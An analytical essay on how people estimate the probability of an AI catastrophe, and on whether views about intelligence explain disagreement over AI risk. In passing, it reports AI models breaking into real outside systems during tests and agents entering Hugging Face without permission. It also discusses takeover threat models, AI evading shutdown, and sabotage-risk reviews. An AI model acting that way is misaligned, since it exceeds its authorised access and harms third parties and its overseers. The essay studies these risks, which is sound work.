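People who repeat an estimate can also change the event it refers to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as having estimated a 25% chance of human extinction. In September 2025, Amodei said there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean something short of extinction.

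The table lists the main figures. Those for groups are medians.

| Who and when | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or permanent and severe loss of human power | No date | 5% |
| Expert panel, mid-2026 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | By 2100 | 5% |
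| Four AI models, September 2026 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | By 2100 | 12.3% |
| Alexander, various dates | Extinction caused by AI | No date | 20–33% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Three years, if companies don't act | Nearly 50% |

Definitions explain only part of the difference. The expert panel gave a 0.3% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030. Christiano's takeover might kill nobody, but both forecasts can be right only if it would kill less than a tenth of humanity in most cases.

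### How people arrive at a number

Most people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe read the arguments, think about them and choose a number that matches how worried they feel. According to Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

Others break the question into steps and multiply the probabilities. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, used this approach to get about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by AI that escapes human control. The result is very sensitive to small disagreements about each step. Suppose that a catastrophe requires six things to happen, such as someone building a superintelligence and its goals turning out badly. If each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the total is 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. If each has an 80% chance, the total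 is 26%. Two people could therefore seem to agree that every step is "quite possible" but reach estimates as far apart as those of Bates and Alexander. Splitting the story into more steps also tends to lower the estimate, and it is easy to forget other routes to the same disaster.

Bates warns that averages are misleading when the steps are very uncertain. For example, someone might think there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 30%. The average is about 3%, although this person doesn't believe the true risk is 3%. The average is still the right figure for an expected-value calculation, but it doesn't show that nearly all the danger comes from the less likely possibility. Research that could determine which possibility is correct would be very valuable.

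Some of Christiano's reasoning has this form too. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He also thinks no current method has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control. Multiplying a one-in-three chance of building it by a 30% chance that it then takes over within the year would give his 10%, though he may not have reached it that way.

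Surveys and tournaments collect many people's judgments. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. The tournament encouraged participants to persuade each other, but hardly anyone changed their mind.

In a late 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers, the median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The mean was about 16%, because a minority gave very high figures. When AI Impacts asked other participants about the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording seems to have changed the answers by several percentage points. Only about 15% of the researchers invited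 took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

Since September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly asked four leading AI models for the probability of various disasters and published the median. In the first round, the median forecast was a 0.01% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. When the researchers told each model to assume faster AI progress than it expected, its forecast for 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4.

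These forecasts deserve some attention because an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July. But that benchmark uses questions whose answers become known within a reasonable time. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how the models' performance declines on less ordinary questions. The models have probably also read the human forecasts, so agreement between the two sets of forecasts is weak evidence that either is right.

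### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor make the most careful case against using these figures. They find only three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to someone who doubts it.

A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting similar past events, called a reference class, as insurers do with car accidents. Extinction by AI has no good reference class, because animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people will lose control of a superintelligence. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk, but that this would be the risk from today's technology.

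A forecaster can also calculate a risk from a theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but they can work out the risk from large asteroids because they know how often small ones hit the Earth and how much rarer impacts become as size increases. Forecasters have no comparable theory for predicting what AI companies and governments will do.

That leaves personal judgment, which forecasters can defend by pointing to their record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a good record at predicting elections wouldn't make anyone believe a forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. They also argue that you can't tell from a record whether someone overestimates rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one who reports it and one who never goes below 1%. If the two answer different questions, it would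 take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first had the better Brier score, a measure of forecasting accuracy.

This last argument is weaker than it seems, because most of those trillion questions are needed only to average out luck on questions that the two forecasters would answer identically. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough. A test of only rare events would need far fewer. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events, when the true chance is one in a million, expects about ten of them to happen and will almost certainly see none. Researchers can therefore find out who exaggerates the chance of rare events in general. They still can't find out whether someone good at forecasting floods and bank failures is also good at forecasting extinction, so the lack of a reference class remains the stronger objection.

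Estimates can also depend heavily on how people are asked to give them. When researchers surveyed members of the public alongside the 2022 tournament, changing the answer format lowered the estimates by a factor of about a million, according to a discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The effect on superforecasters may be much smaller, because they are more practised with small probabilities. But Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events, and that the figures might be too high or too low.

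Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too high. People who already worry about AI are more likely to enter AI safety or forecasting, and giving a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause. If they had to rely on anyone's estimate, they would choose the superforecasters', because generalists trained in forecasting have usually made more accurate predictions than specialists. But Todd found that superforecasters have recently underestimated AI's abilities by more than the experts have. This weakens the case for preferring their estimate of the risk of extinction, though it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

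In November 2026, Pinker called figures like Alexander's "moods with decimal points", according to Robbins. He also noted that Alexander's range makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination, citing a betting market for Rubio's chances. The market's estimate comes from people who lose money if they misjudge those chances, whereas nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

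Listeners can easily miss this difference. *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) compares a researcher's 20% to a financial adviser's statement that a portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust. A client who learned that the adviser had guessed would be angry, even if the guess was sincere. Most people hear probabilities in weather forecasts and before surgery, where someone has checked them against outcomes.

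Pinker's phrase fits the way many people choose a figure, but a mood can be a response to evidence. A doctor who feels uneasy about a patient may be right before she can say why, so it makes sense to ask her what she noticed. Similarly, it makes sense to examine the arguments about AI's goals, abilities and control instead of averaging people's estimates.

### Can governments avoid choosing a probability?

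The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a decision implies a probability even when the person making it refuses to state one. The philosopher Frank Ramsey observed in 1926 that anyone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run. Similarly, a government that rejects a precaution is acting as if the risk were too small to justify it. Someone who knows that a £100 device would prevent a £10,000 loss, and still refuses to buy it, is acting as if the loss had less than a 1% chance of happening.

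This reply is correct, but it supports a figure of 25% less strongly than the person quoting it might want. A decision only shows whether the decision-maker puts the chance of catastrophe above or below some threshold, so a government can often choose sensibly without deciding whether the chance is 3% or 25%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also have a political objection that the reply doesn't answer. They agree that people can in principle assign probabilities to unique events, but they think a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on contested beliefs it can't justify. This is a serious reason to demand more evidence for a ban than for a research grant. But people who reasonably believe that AI might kill them can also object to a state that lets companies impose that risk on them.

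They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader objected that this claim is also a forecast, and that policies should hold up whether the risk is high or low. The inconsistency is real, because if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know whether a restriction would raise or lower it.

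### Does ignorance favour safety or danger?

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argued in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is pretty unlikely. He also thinks that long discussion makes people gloomier, because it is much easier to describe how the world ends than how all its parts keep working together.

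Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) accuses Tyler Cowen of reasoning that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. Its crew might be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium. Someone could list 100 such possibilities, only one of which is that the crew kills everyone, but this wouldn't make the risk 1%, because doubling the length of the list wouldn't halve the danger.

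Alexander is right about this. Every ticket in a large lottery is unlikely to win, but we can't infer from that whether the winner will be a woman. Extinction and survival likewise each include many scenarios. People can also be sure they will lose to a chess program without predicting its moves, although they know far more about its goal than anyone knows about a future AI's.

Cowen could argue from history that none of about a hundred major inventions has killed everyone. Alexander counters that more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times, and the predecessors always died out. He doesn't trust that count either, because some of those species probably evolved into their successors rather than being killed off. He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the choice of reference class determines the answer.

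But Alexander is unfair to Cowen in one respect, because Cowen also gives reasons for going ahead with AI. Cowen considers whether anyone should board a plane without knowing whether it can land, and answers that staying on the ground isn't possible. He thinks the long period of stability that Americans have enjoyed is ending anyway, and that AI would bring immense benefits, help with other dangers and perhaps extend America's lead over China. These are proper reasons, and a high enough value on any of them could outweigh a modest risk. However, they are forecasts. Cowen also expects the good to exceed the bad considerably and sees no prospect of international cooperation, so he can't consistently dismiss other people's predictions on the grounds that nobody can foresee such things.

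People can also make the opposite mistake, by treating ignorance as evidence of doom. Alexander writes that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance. He doesn't apply this rule to AI, and says that his own 33% comes from a lot of thought. Applying it to AI would give inconsistent results, because AI might lead to extinction, a golden age, a dictatorship or not much change, and these four can't each have a 50% chance. Dividing the total equally gives extinction 25%. Splitting the golden age into two kinds lowers that to 20%, although nobody has learned anything about AI. "Nobody has shown that it's safe, so it will probably kill us" is therefore no better than the argument that Alexander attacks. Both high and low estimates need positive reasons, such as evidence about the goals that training produces.

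### One precaution at three probabilities

The value of spending money to reduce the risk of extinction from AI depends on how large that risk is. Suppose governments could remove a tenth of the risk by spending $1 trillion on outside testing, emergency plans and protecting AI models from theft. There are about 8.3 billion people, so cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives on average, as the mathematician Gowers (2026) notes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*.

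The calculation uses a value of $1 million per life, far less than American agencies use when they assess safety rules. The three probabilities are roughly the estimates given by the superforecasters, the tournament's AI experts and Alexander.

| Chance of extinction | Reduction, in percentage points | Expected lives saved | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.04 | 3.3 million | $3.3 trillion |
| 3% | 0.3 | 25 million | $25 trillion |
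| 25% | 2.5 | 208 million | $208 trillion |

The programme is worth its cost in every row of the table. It would break even at a risk of 0.12%, so a superforecaster and Alexander could both vote for it without agreeing on the risk. If it cost $10 trillion, the break-even risk would be 1.2%, and someone who puts the risk at 0.4% should reject it. If it cost $100 trillion, which is not much less than the world produces in a year, the break-even risk would be 12%, and only someone with an estimate like Alexander's should support it.

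Christiano's own proposal is somewhere in the middle. He wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Better security would be worth having at almost any level of risk, if only to stop criminals stealing the models. The pause is harder to justify at 0.4%, because it gives up whatever the better algorithms would have achieved. About 60 million people die each year, so if the $1 trillion programme also delayed medical advances that would have prevented 5% of one year's deaths, three million more people would die. That would cancel nearly all the programme's benefit at 0.4%, and it would no longer be worth the money, but at 25% it would cancel only a small share of the benefit.

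Counting future generations changes the result much more. If extinction is a thousand times worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it prevents so many later lives, even the $100 trillion version breaks even at about 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any sacrifice. On this view, almost any p(doom) justifies almost any precaution, so estimating it no longer helps anyone decide.

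The assumption that a policy would cut the risk by a tenth matters as much as p(doom), but people discuss it far less. If the $1 trillion programme removed only a hundredth of the risk, its break-even point would rise to 1.2%, and the superforecaster would vote against it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would increase the risk, a higher p(doom) could make a restriction look worse. A policy that raised a 25% risk by a tenth, to 27.5%, would add 208 million expected deaths.

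A person's p(doom) also includes a guess about what other people will do. Someone might say 3% because she expects governments to take precautions, so citing her figure as a reason not to take them would be circular. To decide whether to take a precaution, a government would need to know the risk with and without it. The Forecasting Research Institute has started using its AI models to produce forecasts that assume particular policies, though it calls the results preliminary.

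## If AI is less intelligent than claimed, is it less dangerous?

Many people put the chance of an AI catastrophe near zero because they think AI is less intelligent than its makers claim. If they are right, a takeover by a superintelligence is less likely, at least for now. But misuse, accidents and job losses require much less intelligence than a takeover would. People who overestimate a system may also cause accidents by trusting it too much.

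If a harm requires an ability that AI lacks, AI won't cause that harm. This argument is valid, but it covers only the harms that require the missing ability. To take over, an AI would have to outplan people and stay ahead while they tried to stop it. A criminal, however, may need AI to have only one skill that he lacks. For example, a program that doesn't understand what it says can still imitate a woman's voice well enough to trick her father into sending money.

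Job losses depend on what employers believe AI can do, as well as on what it can actually do. Managers who overrate a chatbot may replace their support staff with it even if it does the job badly.

An accident requires a system that can do damage and isn't reliable enough to avoid it. The number of accidents also depends on how much people use the system. Suppose a new model makes a tenth as many mistakes per job as the old one, so people give it a thousand times as many jobs. The total number of mistakes then rises a hundredfold.

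### What Kelly, LeCun and Jordan rule out

Kevin Kelly considers a takeover very unlikely, partly because he expects no machine to be better than people at everything, but that doesn't rule out any of the four harms. To take over, an AI would need to be better than people only at the skills a takeover depends on. Tigers are stronger than people and see better in the dark, but people have driven them out of most of their former range. Kelly's other main premise, that thinking achieves little without experiments, is more reassuring about a takeover, because people would have time to notice an AI that had to build laboratories and wait for results. It offers little reassurance about misuse, because criminals can do plenty of harm with methods that already work.

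Yann LeCun's first premise is that language models have no world model and so can't plan well. If he is right, a language model is unlikely to take over. But his company wants to build machines that do have world models, so this premise can't explain why he is relaxed about those. For them he relies on a second premise, that engineers will give such machines safe objectives and guardrails. That is a claim about engineering, and a machine's level of intelligence doesn't settle whether it is true. This approach also offers little protection against misuse, because a criminal who controlled the machine could choose its objectives.

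In his interview with Cerf, Michael I. Jordan says Geoffrey Hinton believes that scientists have worked out how the brain learns and can reproduce it in silicon. On this view, they could then make any number of copies and combine what the copies learn, and the resulting exponential growth would lead to superintelligence. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. He has a point about the brain, which nobody fully understands, but companies already run many copies of the same model at once. They also built today's systems without working out how the brain works, so refuting Hinton's argument would not rule out other routes to superintelligence.

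Jordan blames the hacking of Hugging Face in July on bad engineering, and he expects more such episodes. He says chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. On jobs, he argues that children want a human teacher and patients want a human doctor. If he's right, customers' preferences protect some jobs, and more intelligent AI wouldn't necessarily change that.

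### Sceptics who want intervention

The events of 2026 gave these sceptics good reason to worry about accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems while taking a hacking test. Their instructions said the test was a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test records. It did not find the fourth, which dated from January, until August. It then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious.

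A less capable model with the same internet connection would probably have failed the test and harmed nobody, so limited ability does protect people from some accidents. But these models were capable enough to do real damage without being superintelligent.

Cal Newport uses the Hugging Face attack to argue that trying to build superintelligence can cause harm even if nobody can build it. He thinks language models are many key innovations away from superintelligence, and that the companies don't know whether it is possible. But he argues that people who believe they are racing to build the most powerful technology ever will care less about the damage they do on the way. He compares OpenAI's experiment to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one of them wins a navigation contest. Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" and wants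 outsiders to intervene. He thinks intervention need not hold back AI in general, because many impressive systems, such as those that predict protein shapes, have little to do with language models.

Newport's argument works only if the companies' beliefs make them careless. He says his sources connected to the companies have increasingly persuaded him that they do, but he also acknowledges that OpenAI may have wanted a good test result before selling shares to the public. That commercial motive would support much the same intervention.

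Gary Marcus reached a similar position earlier. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May he told a US Senate committee that AI needed a safety review before wide release, like the one for new medicines. He saw unreliability as itself a reason for regulation. At the time he was worried less about superintelligence than about mediocre AI that makes things up and is connected to everything.

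### A narrow ability with wide effects

Cryptography protects bank payments, private messages and software updates. Its security depends on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve, so a machine very good at this mathematics could affect nearly everyone. During 2026, AI systems found weaknesses in several cryptographic methods. In July, Anthropic reported that a Claude model working with one researcher had effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard. Experts had already studied HAWK for two years. Halving the strength of a 128-bit key, for example, cuts an attacker's work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

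A model's threat to a bank doesn't depend on whether it can fold laundry or counts as generally intelligent. Even if Kelly and Steven Pinker are right that intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, one of those abilities could be enough to cause a disaster.

The HAWK result probably made people safer. Nobody was using HAWK yet, and its designers withdrew it the next day. A criminal who found a similar flaw in a system that banks rely on could keep it secret and exploit it. The effects of such an ability therefore depend on who has it first and how quickly everyone else can repair their systems.

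### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, April 2025) that intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. They think people can and should stay in control of AI, as they do with other tools, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They also consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

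They consider power the important quantity, and define it as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that people became powerful by using tools and that AI is another tool, so they deny that AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people working with AI. In a podcast described by the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor adds that even a very capable system has real power only if people and institutions choose to give it some.

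They also argue that AI's abilities take a long time to change society, because the change happens in four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, and people and organisations decide whether to use them. Finally, workplaces, laws and habits change to make the most of them. Each stage limits how fast change can happen, and a better model doesn't remove the limits on later stages. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the delay is enormously expensive.

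The original essay supports this with figures on how much people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. These gains are a quarter of the share of hours, so the study counted each hour of AI use as about 25% more productive than an ordinary hour.

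More recent adoption figures look much higher. International Business Times' *AI's Next Infrastructure Question* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which reports that 88% of organisations had adopted AI in 2025. But a company can adopt AI in one department and leave the rest of its work unchanged, so this figure doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor. Medicine fits their view well. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology. It also employs 55% more radiologists than when Hinton said people should stop training them.

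None of this depends on AI being unintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor told readers not to find their view more convincing just because GPT-5 had disappointed them, or less convincing if there were a breakthrough the next day. The Riemann proof is therefore not evidence against their view.

They also say that controlling AI doesn't "even seem particularly hard", even if its goals are not the ones its makers intended. But they accept that someone could agree with their economic argument and reject this one. That concession is important because the evidence from offices and hospitals supports only the economic argument.

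### Where the critics are strongest

Slow adoption protects people from harms caused by adoption, such as losing a job to a machine. It gives much less protection from an attack, such as when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, because the victim doesn't have to adopt anything.

The incidents of 2026 also count against a central claim in Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, that AI's benefits and risks arise when companies deploy it rather than when they develop it. OpenAI's agents and the Claude models in Anthropic's four cases were all being tested at the time. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that connecting a model to the internet is a kind of deployment. But then managing the risks at deployment would also require supervising what companies do inside their laboratories.

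*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, makes a good objection to separating intelligence from power. The most powerful people are rarely the cleverest, but they hire clever people, and an AI could hire people and other AIs. The reply also objects to comparing AI with "people acting with the help of AI", because any improvement in the AI then counts as an improvement in the people.

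After Garry Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, he promoted chess contests for teams of a person and a computer, and for years such teams could beat the best computers. By about 2013, according to the reply, the person had become useless. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they attribute this to the machine's speed and expect such cases to be unusual. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that an AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The model did not outperform them, so this doesn't disprove their forecasting prediction, but the prediction looks much less likely to hold than it did in 2025.

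If AI makes better decisions than the people supervising it, those people may keep control only in name. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Narayanan seems to expect AI to take over most decisions from someone like Tim Cook, the longtime head of Apple. It suggests that even the Industrial Revolution may be too small a comparison. When machines replaced physical labor, people could move to mental work, but it is less obvious what work they could move to if AI replaced that too.

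Williams is broadly sympathetic to this kind of scepticism, but he argues that its best arguments are only about speed and scale. They suggest that change will be slower and more uneven than enthusiasts expect, but don't show that AI's long-term outcome will be different. He adds that none of these arguments is conclusive, so sceptics should accept that they may be wrong.

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. Narayanan (2026) qualified this in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defending the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" and giving self-improvement as an example. He still thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

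People can see AI as a normal technology and still support action to limit its harms. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to bring some of the harms of earlier technologies, such as greater inequality. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call for serious reform of institutions and much more attention to resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. A review in the law journal Jotwell notes that their case against drastic measures doesn't apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

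### How long does a verdict of "low risk" last?

Narayanan and Kapoor call the danger of an AI with catastrophically bad goals "speculative", meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. The comparison is a good argument for measuring AI risk carefully, which they also want. But unlike the asteroid, AI may become more dangerous while researchers are studying it, because its capabilities can grow.

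Anthropic has published its own estimates of this risk. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk from the company's summer 2025 models was "very low, but not fully negligible". The company raised its rating to "low" in August 2026, according to a blog post on the new report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and its efforts to train good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" (goals or behaviour that the developers did not intend).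 The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

Their conclusion has the same form as the sceptics' argument: these models probably can't cause a catastrophe because they aren't capable enough. It is more useful than a general claim about AI because it applies to particular models at a particular date. One of those models was Claude Mythos 5. In June, METR (2026) had given the model 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and found that it sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR judged that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were not hard enough to show the upper limit of its abilities.

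If a safety case relies on AI being weak, it needs replacing as soon as AI is no longer weak, whereas good safeguards might remain useful for longer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous hidden goals, a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail. The risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.05%. If a new model raises the 1% to 30% and nothing else changes, the risk is 1.5%, thirty times as high. To bring it back to 0.05%, the developers would need safeguards that fail less than 2% of the time.

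The weakness may be disappearing quickly. The highest score on Epoch's index rose by 13 points between June and November, and the October review covered models from July. About two weeks after that review, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But METR also thought these models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning of AI speeding up its own development. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limits of its analysis.

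Better tests would help, but they are getting harder to write. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. Outsiders also see only part of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

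### The three claims and four kinds of harm

The table shows how each of the three claims about AI's intelligence, if true, would affect each kind of harm. The claim that nobody can reason about a far more capable AI is no reason to worry less about a takeover, because anyone who accepts it can't predict that such an AI would be harmless either.

| Claim | Takeover by a superintelligence | Misuse | Accidents | Loss of jobs |
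|---|---|---|---|---|
| People overestimate today's AI | Less likely soon, but later systems might be capable of it | Less likely only where AI lacks the skill a criminal needs | More likely where people trust AI too much, but less severe if it can do little damage | Slower, though employers may still cut jobs by mistake |
| Intelligence is not a single scale | Still possible if AI is better at the abilities that decide the contest | Little effect, because one ability can be enough | More likely, because success at one task is a poor guide to the next | Uneven, with some occupations affected long before others |
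| Nobody can reason about far more capable AI | Unknown | No effect on misuse of today's AI | More likely with such an AI, because nobody could say which tests to trust | Unknown in the long run |

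## Do views about intelligence explain who takes AI risk seriously?

Views about intelligence explain some of the disagreement about AI risk, but probably not most of it. In the most detailed study of that disagreement, sceptics and worriers were about equally confident that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Yet after eight weeks of discussion, the worriers' estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was still more than 150 times the sceptics' estimate.

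### Realists and pluralists

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard argue in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) that views about intelligence matter a great deal, because they lead AI researchers to interpret the same results differently. Realists think intelligence is one universal capacity, which scientists can discover and use to rank any intelligent system. This is a stronger form of the single-scale view, because someone could find a single scale useful without believing that a single process lies behind it. Pluralists think there are many kinds of intelligence, each suited to a particular creature and its surroundings, so ranking them makes no sense. Many researchers hold a mixture of the two views, though few say so.

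Desert ants illustrate the difference. On featureless ground, an ant finds its way home by keeping track of how far it has walked and in which directions. In a forest, an animal would do better using landmarks. A realist would say both methods solve the same problem of planning a route. A pluralist would say the animals are doing different things, and only the scientist sees a single problem.

The paper's main example from AI is a pair of publications. In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues described GPT-4 as an early, incomplete version of AGI, and treated its weakness at planning as a missing component that engineers could add. In 2021 Melanie Mitchell had argued that success at narrow tasks need not be a first step towards general intelligence. She borrowed a comparison from the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who said that calling such success progress towards general intelligence was like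 claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. But Mitchell was writing two years before GPT-4 came out, so this pair doesn't show two camps looking at the same results.

A better example is the sudden appearance of new abilities as models grow. Realists tend to see real leaps in reasoning, while pluralists suspect that the leaps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. The ability seems to appear suddenly, although the model improved steadily at getting each digit right. Anyone can check for this by scoring the digits separately, whatever they think intelligence is, so more data can settle at least some of these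 disputes.

Oldenburg and her co-authors think the two views also lead to different fears. Realists worry about superintelligence, look for safety methods that would work on any system, and favour rules based on how capable a model is. Pluralists worry about separate harms such as biased software in criminal courts, lost jobs and misinformation, and they want separate rules for each use. Steven Pinker and Demis Hassabis fit this pattern well. Gary Marcus doesn't fit it, because he thinks superintelligence is a meaningful idea but finds warnings of extinction unconvincing.

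The evidence for all this comes from reading published papers and from a list of signs for recognising each view, such as whether a researcher combines scores from different fields into one. It doesn't include a survey of researchers or an experiment. Views about risk could also shape views about intelligence, because someone who already fears superintelligence has a reason to take general intelligence seriously. A direct test would ask AI researchers what they think intelligence is, show them all the same new result, and see whether their answers predict how they interpret it.

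Pluralism doesn't imply that AI is safe, either. Oldenburg and colleagues admit that if every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, every surviving species is intelligent and the word stops being useful. They suggest asking other questions, including how dangerous a system is to others, which a pluralist can ask about AI without ranking it against people.

### Eight weeks of argument

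The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find the causes of the disagreement by getting people to argue. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which ran in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 worriers. Nine sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The project found the worriers, all experts, through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has put a lot of money into AI safety. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worrier spent 31.

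Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years. They also made forecasts about events that might explain why they disagreed. The table gives the medians.

| | Sceptics | Worriers |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
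| AI beats people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics by 2030 | 20% | 10% |
| Testers find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

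The sceptics contributed little to the worriers' five-point drop. Six worriers lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap very well, because each group could summarise the other's arguments accurately.

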